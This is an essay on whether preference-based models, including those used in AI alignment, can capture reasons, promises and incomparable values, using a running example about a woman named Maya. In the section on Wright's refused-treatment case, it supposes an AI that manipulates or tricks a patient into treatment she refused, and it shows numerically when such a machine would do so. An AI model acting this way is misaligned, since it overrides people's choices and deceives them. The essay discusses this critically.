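Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) contains an influential argument that reasons can come before desires. Nagel distinguishes between motivated desires, roughly those we arrive at by deliberating, and unmotivated desires, those we start from. Maya wants to catch the 8.40 bus on Saturday only because it will take her to Tom's, so her desire is motivated. Humeans think that if we trace such desires back, we always reach an unmotivated one, such as a wish not to let Tom down.

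Nagel grants that whenever someone intentionally pursues a goal, we can truly say that she desires it, but he denies that we can infer from this what moved her.

1. Maya helps Tom because she believes that by helping him she will keep her promise.
2. It follows that she wants to keep her promise.
3. We can say that she wants to simply because she acted on that belief. Her desire is necessary for her action, but "only a logically necessary condition".
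4. The desire therefore need not have contributed to her action. Whatever explains the action also explains the desire, and it may be just the fact that she promised.

Philippa Foot endorsed the argument and illustrated it with a man who goes shopping today because otherwise he will be hungry tomorrow. Foot thought his "desire" to avoid being hungry only indicates the direction in which he is moved. Nagel wanted to show that altruism is rational in the same way as such prudence. If beliefs could move people only with the help of desires they already had, Tom's need for help would be a reason only for people who happened to care about him. Nagel thought someone who ignores another person's suffering is making a mistake.

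If Nagel is right, a preference model can still describe Maya accurately. Hausman held that a promise can affect her choice only by changing her ranking, and Nagel could agree, because on his view she does rank helping first once she has recognized her reason. But a model that takes her ranking as given predicts what she does without including the reason that explains it.

In *A Niggle at Nagel*, Pigden replies on behalf of the Humeans that step 4 does not follow. If John is a son, he has or had parents, but it does not follow that they played no part in producing him. Similarly, if acting on a belief about how to achieve something always implies a desire to achieve it, this may be because such desires help to cause such actions. Pigden thinks that several later philosophers, including John McDowell and Jonathan Dancy, rely on Nagel's argument and offer little else to show that beliefs can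 motivate without desires.

Perhaps Nagel only meant to block the argument from the truism that people want what they pursue to the conclusion that a prior desire causes every action. Pigden answers that this would show only that action without a prior desire is conceptually possible, not that it ever happens. To show that callous people are making a mistake, Nagel needs it to be true that beliefs can move people without a prior desire.

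On Pigden's account, a desire is what underlies a set of dispositions. If Maya wants to keep her promise, she will take the bus if she thinks it will get her there, cycle if the drivers are on strike, and remove whatever stands in her way. Someone who took the bus to keep a promise but would do nothing else to keep it is conceivable, though very strange.

People who keep promises usually show the wider pattern, so Humeans have good grounds for saying that a desire motivates them. But the pattern doesn't show where the desire came from. Maya may have acquired all of these dispositions by recognizing that she had promised. To rule that out, a Humean would have to show that recognizing a promise moves only people who already care about promises or about the person they promised. Neither Pigden's objection to Nagel nor Nagel's own argument settles whether that is true.

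They therefore disagree partly about what rationality includes. Pigden imagines a rational mantis from Mars that finds human brains delicious, knows that it is wrong to eat Pigden's, and has no desire to do the right thing. On the view he attributes to Nagel, this knowledge could stop the mantis, and a mantis that ate his brain anyway would not be fully rational. Pigden thinks the mantis could be callous without making any mistake, and that it is cheating to define rationality so that callousness is irrational.

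### Korsgaard on taking the means to one's ends

Most Humeans accept that people ought to take the means to their ends. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (2008; first published 1997), Christine Korsgaard asks what gives even this requirement its authority.

Suppose that Maya, before she promised Tom anything, has made it her end to hear the concert, and that she can get in only by collecting a ticket before noon. She knows this but stays in bed. She seems to have broken a rule of reason, but none of her desires can supply that rule. Her desire to hear the concert gives her an end, but not a requirement to pursue her ends. She might also have a desire to take the means to her ends, but the requirement is supposed to apply even to people who lack that desire. If she does have it, it only gives her another end, and we would still have to ask why she ought to take the means to that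 one. A utility function can rank collecting the ticket above staying in bed, but it cannot contain the requirement to act on the ranking.

Korsgaard argues that empiricists in Hume's tradition cannot explain how the requirement to take the means to one's ends could guide anyone. If a person's end is whatever she most wants at the moment, and her actions show what she most wants, then Maya most wanted to stay in bed and met the requirement by staying there. Nobody could violate the requirement, so it could not guide anyone. Preference models have the same problem if a preference is just a disposition to choose, because "do what you prefer" would then mean "do whatever you are going to do".

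Korsgaard also argues that earlier rationalists cannot explain how the requirement motivates us. She holds that its authority comes from autonomy, a person's capacity to govern herself. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, describes her account of choice as normative. On such an account, when Maya makes the concert her end, she not only feels drawn to it but also commits herself to it. She fails to honour that commitment by staying in bed.

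Rationalists conclude from this that once Humeans accept one requirement that doesn't come from desires, they lose their main ground for rejecting others, including the categorical imperative. Korsgaard goes further and argues that nobody could be required to take the means to her ends unless some ends were themselves required. For example, if Maya had no reason to stick to her end, she could drop it when the alarm rang, and she would then not be failing to take the means to it.

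A bold Humean can reply that no such requirement exists. Finlay (2023) gives this reply in *Against All Reason?* and thinks that Hume did too. He says that people must be able to disobey a genuine command of reason, and that it must be plainly reasonable to expect them to obey it. He then tries to state the requirement so that it meets both conditions.

Finlay considers a man who wants to give his wife a sapphire ring and can get one only by stealing it. He surely isn't rationally required to steal, so the requirement must be that he either take the means or give up the end. The requirement also can't apply to everything a person desires. Someone might value world peace but believe that only slaughtering half the world's population would bring it about. It would be unreasonable to demand that he either start killing or stop valuing peace. The requirement must therefore concern ends that a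 person *wills*, where willing involves more commitment than desiring.

But the more commitment willing involves, the harder it is to see how anyone could will an end without even trying to take the means she knows are necessary. If Maya is still in bed at noon, perhaps she no longer wills to hear the concert. Finlay concludes that no version of the requirement meets both conditions, and that Humeans have other ways to explain why the requirement seems so obvious.

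This answers Korsgaard, but only by denying that people are ever irrational for failing to pursue their ends, which many philosophers find unbelievable. *Practical Nihilism* treats that denial as a possible position and concludes only that Korsgaard's argument is incomplete. She may have shown that we cannot stop at the view that reason requires only taking means to ends, but she must still exclude the view that it requires nothing.

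A less drastic reply accepts the requirement in its either-or form but denies that morality follows from it. Philosophers have adopted similar formulations partly to avoid what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* calls bootstrapping, in which merely having an immoral attitude gives someone reasons for further immoral ones. The either-or form requires only consistency. On the day of the move, Maya can satisfy it either by giving up the concert or by going and giving up any intention of helping Tom. Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, likewise accepts that practical rationality has a structural part but denies that it reduces to a categorical imperative.

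Korsgaard's argument therefore counts against the claim that preferences supply every requirement on action, but it doesn't yet show that we have reason to keep promises whatever our preferences. To show that, she needs her further claim that some ends are required, which has apparent counterexamples. For example, a smoker who thinks she ought to quit may still make sure to buy cigarettes before the shop closes. She seems perfectly able to take the means to her end, even though nothing requires her to have that end.

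### Wright and the refused treatment

A machine that learns people's objectives from their behaviour, as Russell proposes, needs an assumption about what people are trying to do when they act. Russell assumes that they are trying to satisfy their preferences. In *Humanity Compatible*, an extended abstract that only sketches its argument, Wright (2023) proposes that machines should instead interpret our behaviour as an effort to act autonomously in Kant's sense. Wright argues that people don't only look for efficient means to ends their inclinations give them. They can also have reasons to set themselves an end, such as helping others, or to refuse to break an important promise. Wright infers that people can act for moral reasons from the fact that we hold them responsible for their choices. Many Humeans would agree that people can act for moral reasons, so this alone doesn't decide between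 the two models.

Wright does not propose that machines should be autonomous in Kant's sense. We can program a machine to do what is right, but not to choose freely to do it because it is right. The proposal also does not require machines to test their own maxims, an idea McDonald (2022) discusses in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*. A companion abstract, Wright and Sparks (2023), *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, proposes that machines consider which ends they have good reason to adopt, but it does not propose Kantian autonomy either.

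The main example in Wright's abstract resembles Korsgaard's example of a man whose fear of needles keeps him from having a treatment. Wright's patient refuses a needed treatment because she is afraid of the pain, and Wright stipulates that having it would be best for her overall. Wright argues that, on the economic account, she must be making a mistake that better information would correct. A Kantian can say, more plausibly, that she knows she ought to have the treatment and is giving in to her fear.

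Wright worries that a preference-satisfying machine might then decide that she "really wants" the treatment and force or manipulate her into having it. A Kantian machine would assume that she has willed her own happiness and that she needs the treatment for it, but not that she has willed the treatment. It would first respect her refusal and then help her with her fear. The preference-satisfying machine might also help her with her fear, but only so that she would accept the treatment without protest. It would treat her choice merely as a means to her overall good. Wright fears that powerful machines that treated us this way for long enough would undermine human dignity, even if they made us happy.

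The patient shows what philosophers call weakness of will, which is a problem for preference models in general. Hausman's total ranking is meant both to express a person's overall judgement and to determine what she chooses, but this patient chooses against her judgement. If the ranking follows her judgement, the model wrongly predicts that she will have the treatment. If it follows her choice, the model ranks refusal first and cannot represent her belief that she is choosing badly. A defender can reply that she changed her mind when she saw the needle, which does happen but is hard to believe of someone who keeps telling the nurse that she is being a coward.

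AI researchers have another option, because the noisy-choice formula allows people to choose what they prefer less. Suppose a machine thinks it 90% likely that the patient prefers treatment by a gap of 2 and 10% likely that she prefers refusal by the same gap. With β at 1, she would refuse with probability 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second. After one refusal, the probability that she prefers treatment falls to

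(0.9 × 0.12) / (0.9 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.88) ≈ 0.55.

The machine still assigns a probability slightly above 50% to her having refused something she prefers, and this estimate doesn't require assuming that she lacked information. Wright's claim about the economic account is therefore too strong for models of this kind.

It is more doubtful that they capture weakness of will. The formula treats each refusal as a separate accident, but the patient's fear will be there every time. If she refuses again the next day, the probability that she prefers treatment falls to 0.14, although she may have thought all along that she ought to have it. A modeller could represent fear as a separate influence on her choices, but would then have to decide whether it distorts her preferences or is part of them, and her choices may fit either description. Wright's proposal has a similar difficulty, because the abstract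 doesn't explain how a machine would discover which ends a person has willed.

The incentive for Russell's machine to defer to people depends on them acting on their preferences, which the patient doesn't do. If the machine were confident of this, it would expect to satisfy her preferences better by taking the decision away from her.

The natural remedy is to add a preference against manipulation to the model. Suppose the treatment is worth 10 to the patient, being tricked is worth −15, and going without treatment is worth 0. Tricking her into treatment would then be worth −5 overall, so the machine would leave her alone or try to reassure her. Wright anticipates this reply and says that the machine would at best be treating her like a child who refuses her medicine. The arithmetic partly supports this complaint. If the treatment were worth 20, tricking her into it would be worth 5, and the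 machine would trick her. If she were so trusting that she didn't mind being tricked, the machine would do so for a much smaller benefit. A modeller could prevent this by setting the value of being tricked at −1,000, but that number would come from the modeller's view that manipulation is wrong, not from the patient's preferences.

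## The view that preferences are built from reasons

Kantians can accept that Maya prefers to help Tom, as long as she prefers it because she recognizes a reason to help him. Some philosophers think most preferences arise in this way, including her wish to hear the concert. On their view, preferences are real and predict much of what people do, but they derive from values, norms and reasons. A theorist who takes preferences as given therefore leaves out what produced them. One can hold this view without accepting Kant's claim that some reasons hold whatever a person wants.

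### Desires as responses to apparent reasons

T. M. Scanlon defended a strong version of the view in his book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He had once thought that desires were easier to understand than reasons, but came to think the reverse. He borrows Warren Quinn's example of a man who feels an urge to turn on every radio he sees. The man doesn't want to hear music or news, or even to avoid silence. Scanlon thinks such an urge is not what we ordinarily mean by a desire, because the man sees nothing good about the radios being on. On Scanlon's account, a person desires something when her attention keeps returning to considerations that seem to her to count in favour of it. Maya wants to hear the concert in this sense if she keeps thinking about how good the music will be, and this seems to her a reason to go.

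A consideration can seem to be a reason even to someone who believes it isn't one, as when an ex-smoker wants a cigarette. In *Reasons and Passions*, Scanlon (2002) therefore distinguishes how things seem to us from what we judge on reflection. When he is annoyed with a colleague, embarrassing the colleague may seem to him a reason to bring up a certain incident at a department meeting, but on reflection he judges it a bad reason. The same distinction helps explain the patient who refuses treatment because she is afraid. The pain seems to her a sufficient reason to refuse, even though she judges that it isn't.

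Copp and Sobel (2002), in *Desires, Motives, and Reasons*, object that a baby can want its mother to pick it up, and a cat can want things, although neither has the concept of a reason. They also argue that Humeans can accept much of what Scanlon says. Maya's judgement that she has a reason moves her only if she is rational, and being rational involves a disposition to act on such judgements. A Humean can call that disposition a background desire to do what she has reason to do.

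The baby and the cat are good counterexamples to Scanlon's account of desire in general, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that adults usually base their considered preferences on reasons. The background desire is also too general to explain Maya's ranking, since someone with that desire might help Tom or go to the concert, depending on what she takes her reasons to be.

### Different ways of valuing

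Elizabeth Anderson's *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) adds that we value things in different ways, not just to different degrees. We love some things and respect, admire or enjoy others. Adrian Piper explains in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that, for Anderson, each way of valuing has its own standards for what a person perceives, feels, considers and does. Loving parents are proud when their children achieve something and alarmed when their children are in danger. If Maya respects her promise, she won't look for excuses, and she will apologize if she has to break it. Enjoying music requires nothing like this. A ranking of the two options shows only which one she prefers and leaves out these differences in how she values them.

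Anderson (2001), in *Unstrapping the straitjacket of 'preference'*, observes that economists base their theories of behaviour, welfare and rationality on preference. If Maya ranks helping Tom first, an economist can predict that she will help him, infer that she is better off for helping, and call her choice rational. But the ranking supports the prediction much better than the claim about her welfare, since she may have ranked helping first knowing that it would spoil her Saturday.

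### What a ranking leaves out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply these ideas to AI. They call the approach they criticize *preferentist* and describe it by four theses:

- People act roughly as if they were maximizing the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
- Rational agents maximize expected utility, and researchers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
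- To align an AI system with one person is to make it satisfy her preferences as fully as possible.
- To align it with many people is to make it satisfy their combined preferences as fully as possible.

They call this a cluster of views and say that most work on alignment assumes at least two of them. In place of the last two, they propose that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social roles. Their objections to the first two are more directly relevant to whether preferences can represent reasons.

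Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preference is a thin concept. In any sense of the word, a preference ranks one option above another without specifying what is better about it. Honesty and cruelty, by contrast, are thick evaluative concepts, which both describe and evaluate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think we are unlikely to predict how people would want to rank new options unless we know why they rank options as they do.

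Suppose Tom hires a removal firm on Friday and tells Maya she needn't come. If she ranked helping first because of her promise and his need, she should now prefer the concert. If she mainly wanted to spend an afternoon with him before he left the neighbourhood, she should still turn up. Her original ranking fits both explanations.

A modeller could distinguish them by giving a utility function separate terms for promises, needs and company. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see considerable merit in this but think it isn't enough, because it still assumes that a person can always combine her values into one number. They also warn against treating values as simple features of an outcome. To judge whether an act was helpful, we have to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act contributed to it. If Maya carries six boxes of Tom's books to a skip because she thinks they are rubbish,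 she has moved the boxes without helping him. This second point supports making the terms in the utility function more sophisticated rather than abandoning the function.

### Evaluate, commensurate, decide

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling human decisions in three stages. Maya's original choice might go like this:

1. **Evaluate.** She assesses the options separately by each value that matters to her. The concert comes first for enjoyment. Helping Tom comes first for keeping promises, and also for friendship, because he can't load the van alone.

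2. **Commensurate.** She works out how these assessments bear on one another in this situation. Suppose she rules out any option that breaks a promise, unless keeping it would cause serious hardship. Missing a concert isn't serious hardship, so helping ranks first. The model can also record this justification.

3. **Decide.** She looks for a course of action that fits the ranking, so she turns down the ticket and plans to catch the 8.40 bus.

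If Tom hires the removal firm and releases Maya from her promise, the assessments for promises and friendship change. The concert now ranks first, although she still cares about the same things and weighs them in the same way. The model represents both the change and what stayed the same.

The researchers don't claim that people go through all three stages every time, since habit can store the results of earlier decisions. They mention multi-objective reinforcement learning as one way to build such a model. This method gives each value its own reward, and a further rule might give some values strict priority over others or set a minimum for some of them.

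It would be hard to learn all this from choices alone. Researchers already need extra assumptions to infer a single utility function, and a model with several evaluations and a rule for combining them can fit the same choices in many more ways. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that decisions may reveal too little about people's values. They suggest that language models could help, because they have learned from text roughly how people use words such as "honest" and "helpful". The extra evidence would come largely from what people say about their reasons.

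### When the second stage gives no ranking

Sometimes a person can't settle how to weigh her values against one another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone choosing between staying in a democracy, where she risks poverty, and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may not think that either option is better or that they are equally good.

Maya could face a smaller choice of this kind. On Friday evening her sister asks her to come to a hospital appointment the next afternoon. Her sister could go alone but dreads it. Tom could pay someone to help him, but he can barely afford to. Maya's promise is a reason to help Tom, and her sister's fear is a reason to go to the hospital. Maya thinks it over and can't rank either option above the other.

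Maya might think the two options are equally good. To test this, suppose Tom finds out that hiring someone would cost £20 more than he thought. This slightly strengthens the case for helping him, so if the options had been equal before, Maya should now rank helping him first. If she still can't rank them, they weren't equal. In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) calls this the small improvement argument. Her example is someone who finds neither lemon sorbet nor apple pie tastier, even after adding whipped cream to the pie.

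No utility function can represent such a pattern. Let T be helping Tom as things stood at first, T⁺ helping him when it saves him the extra £20, and S going with her sister:

- U(T) = U(S), because Maya ranks neither above the other.
- U(T⁺) > U(T), because saving Tom £20 is a small improvement.
- Therefore U(T⁺) > U(S), although Maya does not rank T⁺ above S.

Her preferences are incomplete, so they violate the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Chang calls such options *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good.

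She distinguishes this from incommensurability. Two values are incommensurable, in her sense, if no common unit measures both. People can often still rank options that involve such values. For example, no unit measures both a slice of apple pie and a lifetime achievement, but the achievement clearly adds more to a person's well-being. Maya can likewise rank Tom's move above the concert without a common unit for loyalty and music. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use "incommensurable" more loosely, to include cases in which people can't rank the options.

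One of Maya's options may be better without her knowing which. Chang replies that people have authority over which dessert tastes better to them, so ignorance can't explain every such case. That reply is weaker for Maya, who could be wrong about what she owes her sister. Other philosophers think it is indeterminate which option is better. Chang objects that it would then be rational to settle the matter arbitrarily, so indeterminacy doesn't explain why the choice is hard. These explanations have different consequences for preference models. If Maya is merely ignorant, there may be one right utility function that she doesn't know. If the matter is indeterminate, several functions may be equally good. If the options are on a par, no utility function describes them correctly.

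According to Boot's *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice* (2008), Joseph Raz regards such options as incomparable and thinks reason cannot guide the choice between them. Chang thinks Maya can still choose rationally. As the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Hard choices, Fredkin's paradox and is ethics a waste of time* (2018) explains, people in her position can commit themselves to caring about some of the values more than others. Maya might commit herself to being someone her sister can count on, and go to the hospital for that reason. If Chang is right, Maya forms her ranking by choosing, so there was no ranking beforehand for a model to take as given.

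Decision theorists often object that incomplete preferences leave people open to exploitation. Suppose Maya plans to help Tom and save him the extra £20 (T⁺). She swaps this for going with her sister (S), since she ranks neither above the other. For the same reason, she then swaps S for helping Tom without the extra saving (T), and ends up with something worse than she started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the philosopher Elliott Thornley's reply that she can avoid this by never accepting an option she ranks below one she has already turned down. If she keeps track of what she has turned down, she will refuse T after giving up T⁺, so her incomplete preferences needn't leave her worse off.

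A machine that assumes complete preferences will assign numbers to Maya's options anyway. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that such a machine might steer people towards the option with the higher number before they have formed a preference.

### Impulses, social pressure and thick models of value

Even a complete ranking may contain things that a person doesn't value. Hausman included whims in his total rankings because whims affect choices. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that this makes preferences a poor guide to what benefits people. Their paper shares two authors with *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* and extends its criticism to markets and political institutions. They point out that someone who puts her career before her relationships may be ambitious or giving in to social pressure, and that her choices look the same either way. A social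 media company that infers users' preferences from their choices will likewise treat compulsive scrolling as something they want.

Economists have tried to correct for this, for example by disregarding choices people make while addicted, or by asking what they would prefer with full information. Edelman and colleagues answer that we can't work out from preferences which conditions to disregard or what counts as full information. Somebody has to judge that, just as the modeller had to decide how bad it is to trick a patient.

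Their other main objection is that preferences don't include justifications. A person may value honesty because it makes trust possible, or look after her health in order to be there for her children, but a ranking can't record these reasons. Disagreements then look like differences in taste. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, the rankings leave out the arguments about truth, democracy and safety that each group would give the other.

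Edelman and colleagues want AI systems and institutions to use what they call *thick models of value*. These are structured representations that restrict what can count as a value or norm without prescribing which ones people should hold. They compare this to the way a grammar constrains sentences without deciding what anyone says. They describe four ways to build such a model, which researchers can combine:

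- It can restrict what values are about. For example, it might accept only criteria that are part of living well, which would exclude getting rich as a mere means to something else.
- It can require a connection to actual practices, such as a community's acceptance of a norm.
- It can ask what function a value or norm serves. Honesty might qualify because it is useful to many people in many situations.
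- It can require a new value to improve on an old one. Someone torn between honesty and tact might arrive at respect for the person she is talking to, which explains when each matters.

The paper's main example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method that Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues developed. A language model interviews people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some participants began with answers like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". On reflection, they paid attention to things like whether the girl could consult mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

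That is good evidence that people accept the method, but weaker evidence that it finds the values they already had. Edelman and colleagues warn that long conversations with AI systems make it hard to distinguish what users think from suggestions they merely accept, and the same could happen in these interviews. They also acknowledge that thick models are "still mostly theoretical" and have few implementations.

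### How alignment researchers describe values

Smart and colleagues' review of 94 alignment papers suggests that such models are also rare in the research literature. The reviewers selected the 94 from 576 papers published between 2016 and 2024, and two of them read each paper and answered a set of questions about it.

Most of the papers used preferences as a stand-in for values, and only 9% based values on principles. 90% treated values as measurable, and 91% didn't say which group's values they meant. The reviewers classed 66% of the papers' accounts of values as thin and 3% as thick. By "thick" they meant that an account describes values in their social context, which is related to what philosophers mean by the word but not the same.

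Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Pairs of reviewers agreed 86% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, and 75% of the time on whether it defined values. They agreed only 53% of the time on whether an account was thin or thick, about as often as if they had guessed at random. They reported overall agreement of around 85%, but their rates for individual questions average about 70%. They also took Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' critique as one of their starting points. The review gives good evidence that the papers in its sample rely heavily on preferences, but its percentages for thin and thick accounts are very uncertain.

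### Writing reasons into outcomes

Defenders of preference models may reply that a ranking can include reasons if we describe outcomes in enough detail, as Joyce's rule requires. The description of the concert would already mention the broken promise. If Maya keeps promises only when she made them freely, we add whether Tom pressured her. If she values honesty because it makes trust possible, we include outcomes in which honesty has no effect on trust and see how she ranks them.

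Edelman and colleagues say that preferences can't encode justifications "without impractically large state spaces", meaning too many possible situations to handle. If we describe each outcome by 20 yes-or-no facts, for example, there are 2²⁰ outcomes, or a little over a million, and about 550 billion pairs to compare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that a list of comparisons would take up enormous space and give little guidance in situations that aren't on it.

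A utility function could avoid such a list by giving each of the 20 facts a weight and adding the weights up, which takes only 20 numbers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that utility functions are useful in practice largely because they are compact. But simple addition can't express the idea that a promise counts only if Maya made it freely. The modeller has to add a term for that combination of facts, and 20 facts form 190 pairs, as well as many larger combinations.

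A modeller who allowed every possible utility function would have the opposite problem. One such function assigns 1 to the exact Saturday Maya had and 0 to every other possible Saturday. It fits her behaviour perfectly but can't be used to predict what she would do next week. To avoid this, the modeller has to decide in advance which facts could matter to Maya and how they might combine.

Edelman and colleagues raise a similar problem about which comparisons to ask people to make. To find out whether Maya values integrity, we might ask her to choose between telling the truth and being kind, or between keeping a promise and giving in to pressure. We know to ask those questions only because we already understand what integrity is. They conclude that people skilled at eliciting preferences already rely on a theory of values, whether or not they admit it.

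A defender can accept this, since every model needs some theory to select its variables. Economists who study demand for umbrellas include rainfall because they know what umbrellas are for, and their model is no worse for it. A utility function built using a theory of values is still a utility function, and it may predict Maya's choices very well. But the modeller can't claim to have started from her preferences alone, because he had to understand what she might count as a reason before he could describe her options.

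## Whether a ranking of outcomes can reproduce the choices duties require

A modeller who understands Maya's reasons can try to rank outcomes so that, whenever she has a duty, the act it requires has the highest-ranked outcome. Philosophers call this consequentializing a theory of duties, after consequentialism, the view that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. Many philosophers find that view attractive but dislike its best-known version, utilitarianism, which implies that Maya should break her promise whenever doing so would make people even slightly happier overall. They hope to avoid this implication by ranking outcomes differently. A ranking that requires the same acts as Maya's duty may still not explain why she has that duty.

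### The recipe

James Dreier described the method in *Structures of normative theories* (1993). We take whatever features of an act a theory treats as morally relevant and "build them into the consequences". Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, gives much the same instructions, and Jennie Louise calls the result a counterpart of the original theory. In Maya's case, the method has three steps:

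1. List what the duty requires in each case. Maya must keep her promises unless she has a very strong reason not to.
2. Count a breach as part of the outcome. If she goes to the concert, the outcome includes the music, Tom waiting beside the van and the fact that she has broken her word.
3. Rank the outcomes so that the required act comes out best in each case.

The second step works only if an outcome includes more than what an act causes. Going to the concert causes Tom to wait, but it doesn't cause Maya to break her promise in the same way, because going is how she breaks it. Utilitarians usually count only what an act causes, since they care only about happiness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, it is now standard to include everything that would be true if the person performed the act.

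Suppose helping Tom is worth 6, the concert is worth 10 and a breach is worth −8. Going to the concert is then worth 10 − 8 = 2, so Maya helps. She would break her word for any concert worth more than 14. Such a limit may be right for a duty that allows exceptions, although 14 may be the wrong place for it. If she could save a stranger's life on Saturday afternoon, most people would want her to let Tom down.

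For theories that allow no exceptions, Dreier gives breaches lexical priority, so we compare outcomes by their breaches first and consider anything else only to break a tie. S. A. Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017) describes a similar treatment of an absolute ban on lying, in which each person assigns infinite disvalue to her own lies.

The recipe works even for theories that have nothing to do with outcomes. The encyclopedia's example is the view that acts are right if they accord with God's will, and that God wills us to obey the Ten Commandments. To consequentialize this view, we rank every outcome in which a person breaks no commandment above every outcome in which she breaks one. More generally, we can rank the outcome of each permitted act above the outcomes of the forbidden alternatives. This reproduces the theory's verdicts whenever they are orderly enough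 to form a ranking. *Going Algorithmic*, a recent book chapter on the recipe, quotes a passage in which Portmore says he thinks the verdicts of any "remotely plausible" theory are orderly enough.

### Breaking one promise to prevent other breaches

If a broken promise is simply a bad thing, two are normally worse than one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. If each broken promise counts as −8, the outcome is worth −8 if Abe breaks his promise and −16 if he keeps it, so the ranking favours breaking it. Most people think he should keep it. They treat the duty as a constraint, which forbids an act even when performing it would lead to fewer acts of the same kind.

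Consequentializers usually respond by giving each person a separate ranking. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so his own breach can count more heavily in his ranking than Bert's and Carl's, while all three count equally in a bystander's. Amartya Sen proposed rankings of this kind in the early 1980s.

Giving each person a separate ranking doesn't help when the same person would commit all the breaches. Suppose Maya has also promised to help two other friends on Sunday, and she knows that carrying Tom's boxes will leave her back too sore to help either of them. If we set everything else aside, helping Tom is worth −16 because she would break two promises, and letting him down is worth −8, so the model implies that she should break her promise to Tom. People may disagree about this case, but many would say that she must not kill one person now, even to prevent herself from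 killing two people later.

To reproduce that verdict, the modeller can give more weight to a breach Maya would commit now. If the present breach counts as −20 and each later one as −8, letting Tom down is worth −20 and keeping her promise to him, which leads to two later breaches, is worth −16, so she helps him. This makes the ranking relative to the time as well as to the person. On Sunday, each breach that counted as −8 the day before will count as −20.

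The new weight makes Maya's preference change over time. On Thursday, all three breaches are in the future and count equally, so she would rather let Tom down on Saturday than let two friends down on Sunday. By Saturday she has the opposite preference. She therefore has a motive on Thursday to make herself unable to help Tom, unless the model counts doing so as a breach. A reward function that stays fixed over time cannot represent this reversal without further changes.

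With the weight of −20, she would also turn down any concert worth less than 26, whereas the limit was 14 before. If 14 was right, the modeller could instead leave the present breach at −8 and count each later one as −3. Letting Tom down would then be worth −8 and keeping the promise −6. In both versions, preventing three later breaches would still justify one now. The modeller has to choose a weight for every such comparison, guided by what the duty requires.

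### The last apple

So far, the value of an outcome has not depended on what else Maya could have chosen. Sen argued that social norms can make a person's choices depend on the menu of available options. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) uses his example of a dinner guest who would like an apple but politely takes nothing because only one is left in the basket. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one.

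Her choices violate a standard consistency condition, which Sen himself had named condition α. If someone chooses an option from a larger menu, she must also choose it from any smaller menu that includes it. No utility function over "nothing" and "an apple" fits the guest:

- When there is one apple, she takes nothing, so U(nothing) > U(apple).
- When there are two, she takes one of them, so U(apple) > U(nothing).

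Sen (1997) argues in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that preferences can depend on the process of choosing, including who chooses. A guest might be delighted if her host put the last apple on her plate, although she would not take it herself.

The obvious repair is to describe the options more fully, so that taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different outcomes. Suppose that eating an apple is worth 2, taking nothing is worth 0 and rudeness is worth −3. Taking one of two apples is then worth 2, while taking the last one is rude and so worth −1. The guest therefore takes an apple only when there are two. This is the same method as counting Maya's breach as part of the outcome.

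Bossert and Suzumura offer another repair, which keeps the guest's liking for apples unchanged and puts the norm outside her ranking. They list the options that the norm forbids on each menu. On their account, a choice is rational if the norm allows it and the person ranks it at least as high as every other allowed option. When the basket holds one apple, politeness forbids taking it, so the guest's only allowed option is to take nothing. Maya can likewise rank the concert first even though her promise rules it out. This fits the way people ordinarily talk about preferences, and it resembles Lehtinen's suggestion about commitments.

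Other menu effects arise from information rather than norms. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but would decline if the acquaintance also offered cocaine. The offer of cocaine changes what he believes about the acquaintance and therefore what he expects tea there to be like. A modeller can handle this case by distinguishing the items on the menu from the consequences of choosing them.

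Bossert and Suzumura's method can accommodate any norm that leaves at least one option open on every menu, though they don't claim that every such norm is desirable. Because the method is so flexible, a modeller could make any behaviour count as rational by assuming that a norm forbade everything the person didn't choose. To avoid this, the modeller needs evidence of the norm other than the choices being explained, such as what people say about good manners.

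### Which redescriptions are legitimate

Redescribing outcomes can also make any behaviour look consistent. John Broome discusses this problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with the example of Maurice, who is choosing a holiday. Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and he prefers staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go climbing.

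These preferences are circular, so they are not transitive. Maurice can reply that staying home when he could have gone to Rome is a different outcome from staying home when he could have gone mountaineering. If we treat them as two outcomes, he ranks home-instead-of-Rome above Rome, Rome above mountaineering, and mountaineering above home-instead-of-mountaineering, which is consistent.

Anyone with circular preferences could make the same reply, even without a reason like Maurice's. If we always accepted it, transitivity would rule out no pattern of choices. Broome therefore proposes that we distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice may be such a difference, and a broken promise surely is. The modeller may therefore separate "concert" from "concert, promise to Tom broken", but not "concert on an even-numbered date"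 from "concert on an odd-numbered date" just to make Maya's choices consistent.

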